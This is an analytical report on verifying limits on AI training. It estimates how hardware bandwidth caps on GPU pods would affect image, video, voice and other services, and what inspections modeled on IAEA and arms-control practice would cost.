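The limiter could still be useful where the parties mostly trust each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have in mind a voluntary measure within one country, which a regulator might later make compulsory. To falsify its readings, a company would need its own engineers to cooperate, or at least stay silent. For an international agreement, the couple of person-weeks is better seen as the effort needed to build a prototype. Most of the expense would come from moving the limiter onto separate equipment and guarding it.

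### Limiters on network processors

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the hardware engineering firm Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of each server tray, the removable unit that holds a few of a rack's GPUs. The limiter runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network card with its own processor and memory. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the work as a success but don't give the limiter's speed, its price or any measurement of its effect on inference.

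Unlike ordinary monitoring software, a DPU can enforce the cap without relying on the server's main processor, so an operator who controls the server would also have to break into the DPU or bypass it. But the DPU is itself a programmable computer, so Cankaya's objection to foreign chips and software still applies.

Other tests by Amodo, reported in *Network Traffic Hashing*, give some idea of a DPU's speed. They measured how fast a BlueField-3, Nvidia's 400 Gb/s DPU, could compute a digital fingerprint of all the traffic on a link, as a network tap might. The card reached only about 162 Gb/s using its built-in encryption hardware. Memory was the bottleneck, because the card had to read every piece of data from memory and then write it back. Amodo concluded that the card was not a viable way to fingerprint traffic at 400 Gb/s.

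A bandwidth limiter's task is much simpler, because it only has to count and delay data, without processing the contents. A cap of 1 MB/s is only 0.008 Gb/s, so even if the card had to fingerprint everything that passed through, 162 Gb/s would be about 20,000 times faster than necessary. High speed matters only while the operator loads a model, and the added delay is minor. At 162 Gb/s, Llama 3.1 405B would load in about 40 seconds instead of 16.

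It is less clear how a limit on each tray would work in a modern rack. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks have 18 trays of four GPUs, and GPUs in different trays exchange data over separate fast links that bypass the network cards. Inference needs those links, so the limiters would have to limit only the traffic leaving the rack. Each pod would need 18 devices instead of one, and the verifier would also have to check that no tray had another network port in use.

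If each tray had its own limiter, the rack's cap would also have to be divided among the trays. With a cap of 1 MB/s, an equal share would be about 56 KB/s per tray, and a busy tray could run short while others had capacity to spare. A single limiter at the edge of the rack would avoid this and would probably be easier to inspect.

### Why the results don't settle the cost for a rack

The broad finding probably carries over to larger systems, since ordinary training requires GPUs to exchange gradients however many are used. The particular thresholds are much less likely to hold there, because they depend on how much work the hardware does.

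The text test used a very light load by current standards. It sent one request every two seconds and produced answers of about 500 words, which is roughly 330 tokens per second, or 170 for each of the two GPUs running the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a rate about 60 times as high for DeepSeek-R1 on newer hardware.

If the 10 KB/s average came from the same request rate, the traffic was about 30 bytes per answer token. At 30 bytes per token, a 72-GPU rack serving R1 would produce around 22 MB/s, or 22 times the proposed hard limit. This calculation is crude because the measured traffic includes prompts and perhaps some background activity that wouldn't grow with the load. But the rack would exceed the limit even at two bytes per token, so a cap that four A100s stayed under could greatly reduce a modern rack's throughput.

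Using small models also avoided the main difficulty with pods. Llama 2 70B fitted inside one server, so the boundary never split a model or separated it from its stored conversations. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production systems divide models in several ways at once and that their tests did not account for optimisations such as KV caching. They expect similar results on better hardware. That seems reasonable for the gap between training and inference, but not for how a limit affects throughput.

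Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design for current racks that limits each pod of 72 GPUs to 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. This cap is 125 times the hard limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, and 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's illustrative limit. The company, which develops verification technology, has not yet built the system but plans to test a prototype at a partner's cluster.

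Lucid Computing set the cap by estimating the most data a rack could usefully receive. A rack running a model with about six trillion weights could read about 450,000 prompt tokens per second. At four bytes each, that is 1.8 MB/s of text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with the usual packaging. Prompts full of images could raise that to 30 to 60 MB/s. The cap is at least twice the highest of these figures, so the company expects operators not to notice it. An AI model produced the calculation, and nobody has yet checked it against a real rack.

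Low-communication training of a model like R1, at 13.4 MB/s, would fit comfortably under a cap this high, so Lucid Computing adds other restrictions. It limits the memory in each pod and sends every request to a randomly chosen pod, so that pods cannot easily pass training data to one another. The design also has a narrower aim, which is to stop the training of models larger than today's biggest, and it gives weaker guarantees for smaller ones.

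Random routing could require much more computing, because a follow-up message would usually arrive at a pod without the stored KV cache. In DeepSeek's coding sessions, this would cause the 76-fold increase in reading described earlier. Lucid Computing's bandwidth estimate includes the resent text, but the company doesn't estimate how much computing the operator would lose by processing it. A system could lose a large share of its useful output this way without ever exceeding its cap.

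Developers would also have to move web searches, code execution and other tools out of the pod, so that only requests and answers crossed the boundary. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers. It expects ordinary text services to need modest re-engineering, but expects much more disruption for researchers who debug code interactively or install software as they work.

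### An experiment that would measure the loss

None of these tests measured the cost to an operator. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recorded traffic, but low traffic does not prove that a cap is harmless. A 1.4 MB image takes about a tenth of a millisecond to send over an uncapped 100 Gb/s link and 1.4 seconds under a 1 MB/s cap, but five-minute traffic averages would not show the delay.

A useful experiment would need at least two current racks, a large mixture-of-experts model and the serving software that companies really use. The researchers would replay the same recorded requests under three arrangements:

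1. The racks work together over their normal network.
2. Each rack is a separate pod, but the link for requests and answers has no cap.
3. Each rack is a separate pod, and a hardware limiter caps the link.

Call the throughput in the three cases $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$, measured with the same speed for each user. The loss from dividing the racks into pods is $1 - T_2/T_1$, the further loss from the cap is $1 - T_3/T_2$, and the total is

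$$f = 1 - \frac{T_3}{T_1}.$$

If the division reduced output by 10% and the cap took another 5% of what remained, the total loss would be 14.5%, and the operator would need about 17% more hardware to make up for it. The two losses are worth separating because the first depends on the size of the pod, while a verifier can reduce the second by raising the cap.

The recorded requests should include long sessions with coding agents, short chats and images, and should arrive in realistic bursts. The researchers could repeat the third arrangement at 1 Mb/s, 8 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s, with and without random routing. They would need to record throughput, how long users waited for an answer to begin, and how many requests failed. Running each of the three basic arrangements for a week on two racks would take about 73,000 GPU-hours in total.

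A test on two racks would not show how hard it is to spread users evenly over hundreds of pods. A large AI company could test that by converting a few dozen of its own racks and comparing them with the rest on live traffic. It would only need to publish the percentage lost, ideally after an outside auditor had checked the measurements.

Even measuring traffic without limiting it would help with choosing a cap. Cankaya lists the mix of traffic entering and leaving AI data centres as an open question. Besides prompts and answers, this traffic can include file transfers, messages from software that coordinates servers, and remote logins by engineers. Operators could use counters they already have to record the totals at the edge of each rack for a few weeks and find out how much of that traffic a cap would have to allow.

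## Usage data on the services a limit might block: images, video and voice

Scher and Thiergart feared that a bandwidth limit might block images, audio and video. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their 2026 tests ease this concern, but their image test made only one picture every two seconds, far fewer than a rack would make at full load.

### How much fits through the link

An uncompressed colour image takes 24 bits per pixel. Lossless compression, which preserves every pixel, roughly halves that, according to Web Almanac's *Media*, a survey of more than 10 million web pages in 2024. Most websites use lossy compression, which discards detail that people hardly notice. The median image in the survey took 2.1 bits per pixel, and the median for AVIF, a newer format, was 1.4.

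A 1024 × 1024 image is therefore about 1.6 MB with lossless compression, 275 KB at the median compression for web images and 184 KB at the median for AVIF. The images in the 2026 test were roughly 1.4 MB each, so they probably crossed the link in a lossless format. Ordinary web compression would have cut the traffic to about a fifth.

Streaming services typically send 720p video (1280 × 720 pixels) at around 2.5 Mb/s. Modern codecs such as Opus carry clear speech at about 24 kb/s, compared with 64 kb/s on a traditional digital phone line. The table compares Scher and Thiergart's illustrative limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) with the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

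| Content leaving the pod | Size or rate | At 1 Mb/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image as sent in the 2026 test | about 1.4 MB | one every 11 seconds | 0.7 per second |
| Image at the web's median compression | 275 KB | one every 2.2 seconds | 3.6 per second |
| Image at the AVIF median | 184 KB | one every 1.5 seconds | 5.4 per second |
| Five-second video clip, 720p | about 1.6 MB | one every 12.5 seconds | 0.6 per second |
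| Live video, 720p | 2.5 Mb/s | none | 3 streams |
| Live speech | 24 kb/s | 41 streams | 333 streams |

### Images at full load

Current hardware can generate images much faster than this. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 0.98 images per second for a single H100 running Stable Diffusion XL, the model in the 2026 test. That is twice the rate in the test. In the September 2025 round of MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for AI hardware, Nvidia reported a record of 4.07 images per second per chip. A rack of 72 such chips would generate 293 images per second, or about 81 MB/s of files at the web's median compression. A cap of 1 MB/s would hold back almost 99% of those images.

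Stable Diffusion XL dates from 2023, and newer models need more computing for each image. The Chinese edition of the same site, Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习产品性能中心*, gives 0.47 images per second for the FLUX image generator on one B200. A rack of 72 would make 34 images per second and, if they are the same size, need 9.3 MB/s. The 1 MB/s cap would cut its output by 89%, and the 1 Mb/s cap by nearly 99%.

A rack would stay within 1 MB/s only if the model used about 20 seconds of chip time per image. Some commercial image models may be that slow, but their makers don't publish the figures. With faster models, Scher and Thiergart's concern was justified, at least for rack-sized pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend basing limits on the request rate and the size of the content.

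### Video and interactive worlds

Video files are larger, but generating them takes so much arithmetic that a rack produces very few. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium that runs MLPerf, describes a test using Wan2.2, a video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model generates the whole clip at once, starting with random noise and refining a compact numerical version of the clip, called a latent, over 20 steps. A separate decoder then turns the latent into 81 frames, which play for about five seconds. The frames take up 224 MB uncompressed and about 1.6 MB at normal streaming quality.

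Nvidia reports that a rack of 72 GB300 chips made 0.655 of these clips per second, or about 1 MB/s, which is almost exactly the higher limit. Under the 1 Mb/s limit, the rack would lose 88% of its output. A full rack therefore seems to need less bandwidth for video than for images, which was also true of the four GPUs in the 2026 test.

Faster video generation would increase the data rate a rack needs. In the MLPerf round of April 2026, Nvidia reported 0.059 clips per second from a server with eight B300 chips. In the next round the figure was 0.078, about a third higher. A model that needed four steps instead of 20 could make roughly five times as many clips, and a rack running it would need about 5 MB/s.

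At 1 Mb/s, the finished clip would take 12.5 seconds to send, after about six seconds of work by the whole rack. Users would find that wait annoying but tolerable. An interactive video world doesn't allow such a wait, because the model generates the scene while the user moves through it. At 720p, the 1 Mb/s link couldn't carry one session, and the 1 MB/s link could carry three.

With a model as slow as Wan2.2, a rack could generate only about three live streams anyway. No company could afford to give a whole rack to three players, so a commercial service would need a much more efficient model. If one chip could serve one player, a rack would send 22.5 MB/s. Interactive worlds are therefore among the services a tight limit would be most likely to block.

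### Voice

A voice call needs little bandwidth, but a rack can serve many callers. People speak about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens per second. At the 10,000 tokens per second per GPU that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume for DeepSeek-R1, a 72-GPU rack could in principle write the words for more than 200,000 people talking at once. The 1 MB/s link could carry audio for 333 of them.

The simplest solution is to convert between speech and text outside the pod. At two bytes per token, the text of a conversation needs about 7 bytes per second, compared with 3,000 for the audio. However, the conversion adds a delay, and the language model no longer receives the speaker's tone of voice. Models that take in and produce sound directly would have to work differently or stay within the limit.

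The chips that do the conversion would need a faster link of their own. Nvidia reports that one GPU can transcribe speech at 5,667 tokens per second with Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model. That is enough for about 1,700 live speakers, whose audio would total roughly 5 MB/s. But Whisper fits on a single chip, so the operator could run it on isolated chips that would be little use for training a large language model.

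### Photos, documents, screens and cameras

Some services receive far more data than they send. MLCommons describes one at Shopify, an e-commerce company whose systems process 40 million products a day. In the MLPerf version, a model takes a product's title, description and photo, and returns a category and a few other details. The same GB300 rack can handle 1,305 products per second, and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack reached 2,393 in a preview result.

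Forty million products a day is 463 per second, which about a third of a GB300 rack could handle. MLCommons doesn't give the size of the photos. At 135 KB each, the median size of the largest image on a mobile web page, the photos would take up 63 MB/s. A limit of 1 MB/s per pod would force the operator to spread the work over 63 pods. If the operator shrank the photos to 12 KB, the median for all web images, six pods would be enough, but the model might miss details.

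A full GB300 rack would take in 176 MB/s of the larger photos, more than even Lucid Computing's much looser cap of 125 MB/s. Lucid based its cap on a far larger model than the Shopify test uses. The test's model has 235 billion weights and can process many more photos per second on the same hardware.

Other large inputs vary in how much an operator could save:

- **Uploaded video.** Ten minutes at 2.5 Mb/s is about 188 MB, which takes 25 minutes to send at 1 Mb/s and about three minutes at 1 MB/s.
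- **Scanned documents.** A hundred pages at 150 dots per inch come to about 57 MB, or nearly eight minutes at 1 Mb/s. Extracting the text first would reduce this to about a second, but would lose diagrams and handwriting.
- **Screenshots.** An AI agent that operates a computer may send one at every step. At 242 KB each and one every five seconds, the 1 MB/s link could serve about 20 agents and the 1 Mb/s link only two. Much of the screen stays the same between steps, so sending only the changes would help.
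- **Robot cameras.** Each 720p feed uses 2.5 Mb/s, so a pod with a 1 MB/s link could watch three. Robots that process video on board and send only short descriptions would avoid the problem.

### Recommendations and weather forecasts

Operators also use accelerators for work unrelated to chatbots or generated pictures, such as recommender systems, which choose the products, posts and advertisements that people see. Nvidia reports that a GB200 rack handled 104,637 requests per second in MLPerf's recommendation test. At that rate, a 1 MB/s link would leave less than 10 bytes per request, barely enough for a user's ID number. The operator would have to keep every user's history inside the pod and find a compact way to update it.

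Weather simulation is harder to fit, because neighbouring regions affect each other. If each pod simulates an area of 1,000 by 1,000 grid columns, with 100 atmospheric levels and ten variables stored as four-byte numbers, the cells along its four edges hold about 16 MB of data. The pod must send this data to its neighbours at every time step.

A ten-day forecast in 30-second steps has 28,800 steps. At 1 MB/s, exchanging the edges would take more than five days. At 1 Mb/s it would take 43 days, so the forecast would finish well after the ten days it covers. Real simulations usually exchange more data than this at each step.

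AI weather models, which learn patterns from past weather instead of solving the physical equations, can be small enough to run inside one pod. Many other simulations, such as those of aircraft or fusion reactors, have the same problem with neighbouring regions and may have no such substitute. A research centre that depends on those simulations would probably need an exemption.

### What people use, and what it is worth

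The best usage figures are for ChatGPT in 2025. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that multimedia tasks made up 7% of messages, while writing and seeking information made up 24% each. Statistics OpenAI released in November, covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT's most popular features* (2025), show that more people upload images than create them. A limit that allowed large inputs but blocked image generation would therefore preserve image uploads, the more popular feature.

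A service's share of messages doesn't measure how much people would miss it. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that users were less satisfied with tasks requiring precision, such as those involving images. Image models have had more than a year to improve since then. The figures also leave out dedicated image and video services, whose customers may depend on them for work. MLCommons says professional artists now build entire workflows around video models.

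The share of computing may be much higher than 7%. Based on Nvidia's figures, one FLUX image takes as much time on a B200 as writing about 16,000 tokens with DeepSeek-R1, or roughly 23 answers of 500 words. One five-second Wan2.2 clip takes as much time on a GB300 as writing about a million tokens.

If 7% of requests were for FLUX images and the rest were for 500-word answers from R1, the images would use more than 60% of the computing. The real share is probably lower, because this estimate leaves out the time models spend reading long conversations and the hidden reasoning many of them do before they answer. It also counts every multimedia message as a request for an image.

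There appears to be no published breakdown of computing or revenue by text, images, video and voice, either for a major AI company or for the industry. The nearest figure is an estimate from the market research firm Grand View Research, quoted by MLCommons, that values "multimodal AI" at $1.73 billion in 2024 and projects $10.89 billion by 2030. The category covers reading images as well as generating them, and market forecasts of this kind are weak evidence. Figures for voice use are also missing.

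ChatGPT's traffic allows a rough estimate of the extra hardware a cap would require. TechRadar puts it at about 29,000 messages per second, and 7% of that is about 2,030. If each of those messages produced a 275 KB image with FLUX, the service would need 60 racks without a cap. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second on each rack, it would need 559 racks, which adds about 36,000 chips. Under the limit of 1 megabit per second, it would need more than 4,400 racks. No operator would pay for that many, so the service would shrink or close.

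### Smaller pods for smaller models

Most of that overhead comes from placing image models in pods that are too large for them. FLUX runs on a single chip, so it gains nothing from the fast links in a 72-chip pod. Eight B200s would generate 3.8 images per second, only slightly more than a 1 MB/s link can carry. The ChatGPT example would still need 559 pods, but with eight chips in each, for a total of 4,472 chips, only 4% more than without a cap.

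Video could just fit under an even tighter limit of 1 Mb/s. The server with eight B300 chips makes 0.078 clips per second, or about 122 KB/s. It also makes slightly more clips per chip than the full GB300 rack. But Nvidia reports that a single clip takes 18 seconds on the server, compared with about six on the rack.

These small pods should do little to help a cheat train models. Each has the same slow link as a large pod but much less memory, so it can hold only a smaller model. But small pods would need nine times as many limiters per chip as rack-sized pods, and inspectors would have more boundaries to check.

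The operator would also find it harder to move chips from images to text when demand changes, because SemiAnalysis' tests suggest that isolated groups of eight would be inefficient for large language models. It would have to forecast demand for each kind of service and keep spare capacity for both.

### Limiting only one direction

Scher and Thiergart suggest capping a model's output but not its input. This would suit the Shopify task, because the photos could arrive at full speed and the replies are only about 100 bytes each. At 463 products per second, the replies would total roughly 46 KB/s (0.37 Mb/s), well under the 1 Mb/s limit.

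The reverse should work for image generation. Prompts are short, so the pod could have a slow incoming link and a fast outgoing one. Ordinary distributed training sends gradients both ways, so a pod with only one fast link could not take part efficiently. Chips that process images and chips that generate them would have to be in separate pods, but both could run near full speed.

Photo editing and live video calls would still be a problem because they need a fast link both ways. The verifier would also have to check that each link was slow in the required direction, and that nobody had connected an image-making pod to an image-reading pod to form a hidden two-way route. Nobody has tested training methods designed to exploit one-way links, so this deserves an experiment before a regulator relies on such links.

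### Compression and exempt pods

Scher and Thiergart also suggest compressing content on one side of the link and decompressing it on the other, though they think this could be quite difficult. Standard formats already provide most of the benefit with little effort. A limiter only counts bytes, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the compression software. But moving from typical web compression to AVIF shrinks image files by only another third, and a rack running FLUX would still need about 6 MB/s.

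Another possibility is to send the latent instead of the compressed image and run the decoder outside the pod. This would reduce traffic for some models and increase it for others. Stable Diffusion XL's latent has 65,536 numbers, which take up 131 KB at 16 bits each, about half the size of the compressed image. FLUX's latent has four times as many numbers, so it would be larger than the compressed image.

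Scher and Thiergart would exempt a few pods, under additional oversight, for services that none of these methods can accommodate, and keep the other pods text-only. In the ChatGPT example, 60 racks with links of about 10 MB/s could generate all the images. But those racks would contain 4,320 chips, and low-communication training of a model the size of R1 needs only 13.4 MB/s. If the links were fast in both directions, someone cheating could train on all 60 racks with little delay.

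The additional oversight would therefore have to achieve what the cap achieves elsewhere. The verifier could pass every image through a server it trusts, which would decode and recompress the file. This would destroy most data hidden in the fine detail, although a determined cheat might still get some through. Unlike an ordinary bandwidth limit, it would also expose users' pictures to the verifier's equipment.

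## Precedents from arms control: what inspectors cost

No organisation inspects AI data centres on a large scale, so cost estimates have to come from inspections of things such as uranium, missiles and chemical plants. Those inspections have budgets and legal limits on staff and visits. Using them to estimate the cost for AI also requires a rough idea of how many sites there are and how much work each one needs.

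### The work at a data centre

Inspectors would have other jobs besides making surprise visits to check the pods' cabling and switches. Scher and Thiergart would have them count the chips on the first visit and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Inspectors would also have to service the cameras and the seals (tags that show whether someone has opened a cabinet) and watch the entrances for chips going in or out.

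Inspectors don't need to check every pod on each visit. If a site has $M$ pods and someone has rewired $k$ of them, inspectors who open $n$ pods at random will find at least one rewired pod with probability

$$P = 1 - \binom{M-k}{n}\Big/\binom{M}{n}.$$

If a cheat has rewired 78 of the 782 pods at a 100,000-chip site, inspectors who open 29 pods have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was rewired, provided they recognise the tampering. If the cheat has rewired only eight pods, which still hold about 1,000 chips, the inspectors have to open 244 for the same chance. If each pod takes two people half an hour, a team of four needs about a day for the smaller check and nearly eight days for the larger one.

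Inspection also involves a lot of record-keeping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would make each country register its clusters of AI chips and update the register at least every 90 days. A country would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had overseen its destruction. If 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, inspectors would have to account for 5,000 broken chips a year, or about 14 a day.

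### What a day of nuclear inspection costs

The best-documented precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the agency's operating budget. According to NEI Magazine, inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023 and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 places. The IAEA reports about the same numbers of checks and places for 2024.

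Dividing the budget by the days gives about €12,200 per inspector per day. Adding a proportional share of the agency's spending on management and administration raises this to about €15,600. The budget and the number of days are from different years, and the number of days is a minimum, so €15,000 is a reasonable round number.

The inspector's pay is less than half of this. The agency has roughly 300 inspectors, so they average fewer than 50 days a year each in the field. The budget also covers travel, equipment, laboratories and the analysts who compare what inspectors find with what countries declare. An AI inspectorate would need specialists to examine suspicious network equipment rather than to test samples for uranium.

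Even the €15,000 figure leaves out some costs. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the regular budget pays for inspections, while improvements in equipment and methods increasingly depend on donated money and work. Twenty-three countries and the European Commission run programmes that provide this support. A new AI inspectorate would probably need such support more than the IAEA does, because it would have to develop most of its methods from scratch.

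IAEA inspectors spend an average of about 11 days a year at each site. That average includes many sites with very little nuclear material, so it is probably too low for a large AI data centre. A uranium enrichment plant is a closer match, because its operator could quickly switch the same equipment to a forbidden use.

### Resident teams

Some treaties station inspectors permanently at a site. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and let each side monitor the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The treaty's inspection protocol allowed up to 30 resident inspectors at each plant, enough to keep about five on duty at all hours. According to Scher and colleagues, the inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but could not enter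 the plant.

Watching the gates would be less useful at a data centre, because an AI chip fits in a backpack while a missile needs a very large vehicle. A guard at the gate would also miss any rewiring inside.

Civilian nuclear power is a better guide to the cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant, who go inside the facility. In recent years the commission has billed plant owners a little over $300 an hour for its staff's time. If each inspector works 1,500 hours a year, a pair costs at least $900,000, or about €400,000 per inspector at $1.15 to the euro. Foreign inspectors would probably cost more, since they would need housing, flights and interpreters.

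Two inspectors working ordinary hours leave the site unwatched most of the time. Staffing one post around the clock takes almost six people, so keeping two inspectors on duty at all hours requires 12 staff and costs about €4.8 million a year. A team of 30, as under the INF Treaty, would cost €12 million a year.

### Limits on surprise visits

Arms control treaties usually cap the number of visits, which also limits their cost. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, with up to ten inspectors on a team. The draft AI agreement would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, at sites that other countries suspect of breaking the rules. If each involved ten people for five days, including travel, 20 visits would take 1,000 inspector-days and cost about €15 million.

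That is a small sum for a major country, but it covers only inspections of suspected violations. Routine checks at declared data centres would cost extra. START I, an earlier treaty between the same countries, involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the AI case in that many of the inspected sites belong to private companies. Countries have declared 97 facilities that once produced chemical weapons, and inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. The convention limits most routine visits to commercial plants to 24 or 96 hours, depending on the chemicals they handle. In 96 hours, a team of four could easily complete the smaller pod check but only about half of the larger one.

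US export control officials have the most experience with AI chips themselves. In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised. The Commerce Department does roughly a thousand of these checks a year, for all kinds of exports. An official can count chips during a visit, but the checks are not designed to detect changes to the cabling.

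### A simple cost model

If there are $N$ sites, each with $D$ inspector-days of visits a year and $R$ resident staff, the annual cost in euros is about

$$N\,(15{,}000\,D + 400{,}000\,R).$$

Three levels of inspection give an idea of the range:

- The IAEA's average of 11 days a year would cost €165,000 per site.
- Four visits a year by a team of four, lasting three days each, would take 48 days and cost €720,000.
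- Two resident inspectors on duty at all hours would cost €4.8 million.

At a large site, even the resident team would cost little compared with the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would cost around $3.1 billion. The resident team would cost 0.2% of that each year, or almost 2% of the price of the chips at a site with 10,000 H100s.

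Inspection costs much more relative to the price of the chips when a cluster is small. For a cluster of 16 chips, 11 days of visits a year would cost 38% of the chips' price annually. No government would want to pay that for thousands of small computer rooms, so the minimum cluster size for inspection matters a great deal.

### How the size threshold changes the bill

The draft agreement covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many, and partly because of how little training they could do. The agreement would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. It would take 16 H100s two years to perform that many operations, compared with 12 days for a cluster of 1,000.

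The number of sites above each size is much less certain, as there seems to be no complete public count. The main public dataset, assembled by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, lists about 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimate provide only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. The table below therefore assumes that 200 sites have more than 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and that lowering the threshold tenfold brings in five times as many sites. If no site had more than a million H100-equivalents, the largest 200 would hold roughly 80% of the chips. That fits Scher and colleagues' view that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of chips.

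| Smallest cluster inspected (H100-equivalents) | Time it would need for $10^{24}$ operations | Sites (assumed) | 11 days of visits a year | 48 days of visits a year | Two inspectors always on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 200 | €33 million | €144 million | €960 million |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1,000 | €165 million | €720 million | €4.8 billion |
| 100 | 117 days | 5,000 | €825 million | €3.6 billion | €24 billion |
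| 16 | 2 years | 18,000 | €3.0 billion | €13 billion | €86 billion |

These totals are only as accurate as the assumed number of sites, and twice as many sites would double every total. The comparison between rows is somewhat more reliable, because it depends on how quickly the number of sites rises as the threshold falls.

With a threshold of 10,000, an agency smaller than the IAEA's verification department could visit every site for 48 days a year. Lowering the threshold to 16 would increase the work to 864,000 inspector-days a year, about 60 times what the IAEA carries out now.

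However, the draft agreement allows different inspection methods for different facilities, and would move clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of secure buildings. Under the assumptions in the table, those small clusters hold about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would fit in about 33 sites with 50,000 each.

If the 200 largest existing sites and the 33 new ones had resident teams, and the 800 medium-sized sites had 48 days of visits, inspections would cost about €1.7 billion a year. Ignoring all the small clusters would save only about €160 million, so once the chips have moved, inspecting with a threshold of 16 chips would cost little more than with a threshold of 1,000.

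The greater expense would be finding and moving the small clusters. At roughly 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling, they would need 1.7 gigawatts of power at their new sites. New data centres cost very roughly $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips, so housing the clusters could cost around $17 billion if existing buildings had no room. Universities and small companies would also have to use their own hardware remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way.

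Finding the clusters would also take time. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect the smallest to take up to two years. Governments would use sales records, electricity data, interviews and police work, which the model above does not include.

### Whether a threshold of thousands would be enough

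A higher threshold makes more sense if the training limit is also higher. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations, 1,600 H100s would need two years to reach it, as long as 16 would need to reach the draft agreement's limit. Inspectors could then ignore most small clusters. A ban only on training runs larger than today's biggest would therefore be much cheaper to enforce than a freeze on AI at its 2024 level.

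However, Scher and Thiergart warn that several smaller sites, with around 5,000 chips each, could together carry out a large training run by using methods that need little communication between sites. They conclude that even relatively small data centres may need monitoring if the likely cheat is a government.

The threshold might also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection, and the number of sites in the table would roughly double each year. This is one reason their agreement also restricts research into algorithms.

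Better chips have a similar effect. A B200, which Nvidia introduced after the H100, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so one standard server with eight B200s exceeds the limit of 16. Unless the parties raised the limit, the number of chips a small company could own without inspections would shrink with each generation.

### Cameras in place of visits

Visits alone are a poor way to catch a short violation. If inspectors come at random times, on average $\lambda$ times a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during a violation lasting $T$ years is

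$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

Monthly visits would catch a three-month violation 95% of the time, but a ten-day violation only 28% of the time. Catching 95% of ten-day violations would take about 109 visits a year. Even if each visit were just one day for a team of four, this would cost €6.5 million per site, more than a round-the-clock resident team.

Inspectors would hardly have time to visit the largest sites. A group of 100,000 H100s joined at full speed could reach $10^{24}$ operations in under three hours. The inspectorate would need to monitor these sites constantly and have someone who could respond to an alarm almost immediately.

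Cameras and seals leave a record, so if an operator rewires a pod for ten days and restores it before the next visit, inspectors can still find the broken seal or the recording. The IAEA already uses this method. According to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, it has over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

AI sites would need much more of this equipment per building. With one seal per pod, 30 sites of 100,000 chips would use as many seals as the IAEA has worldwide. With one camera for every ten pods, they would need about 2,300 cameras. Inspectors would also have to replace a seal whenever a technician opened a cabinet for repairs, so seals that report each opening remotely would save a lot of work.

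If cameras and automated traffic checks let a site use two resident inspectors in the daytime instead of 12 around the clock, the saving would be €4 million per site per year. Across 200 sites, the saving would be €800 million a year, part of which would pay for the equipment and for people to review its alarms. The IAEA is trying to make similar savings as its workload grows. Its priorities for outside support include better cameras and a way to track containers of nuclear material without an inspector present.

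### Costs that inspection budgets leave out

Suitable inspectors may be hard to find. Keeping two on duty at each of 200 sites would take 2,400 people, while Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total. Checking a bandwidth limit shouldn't require AI researchers, because the work is mostly tracing cables and testing network equipment. Other parts of the draft agreement would require them, because American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each training run of more than $10^{22}$ operations before it started and confirm that its code used only permitted methods. Since 16 H100s can do that much training in about a week, there could be many runs to approve.

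People who read that code would learn things that AI companies would pay to know. IAEA staff must follow confidentiality rules and face criminal penalties for leaks. An AI inspectorate might also bar its code reviewers from working for AI companies for some time after they leave. If a reviewer worked for five years and then received full pay during a two-year ban, employing them would cost 40% more. A bandwidth limit avoids most of this cost because the inspectors who enforce it never see the code.

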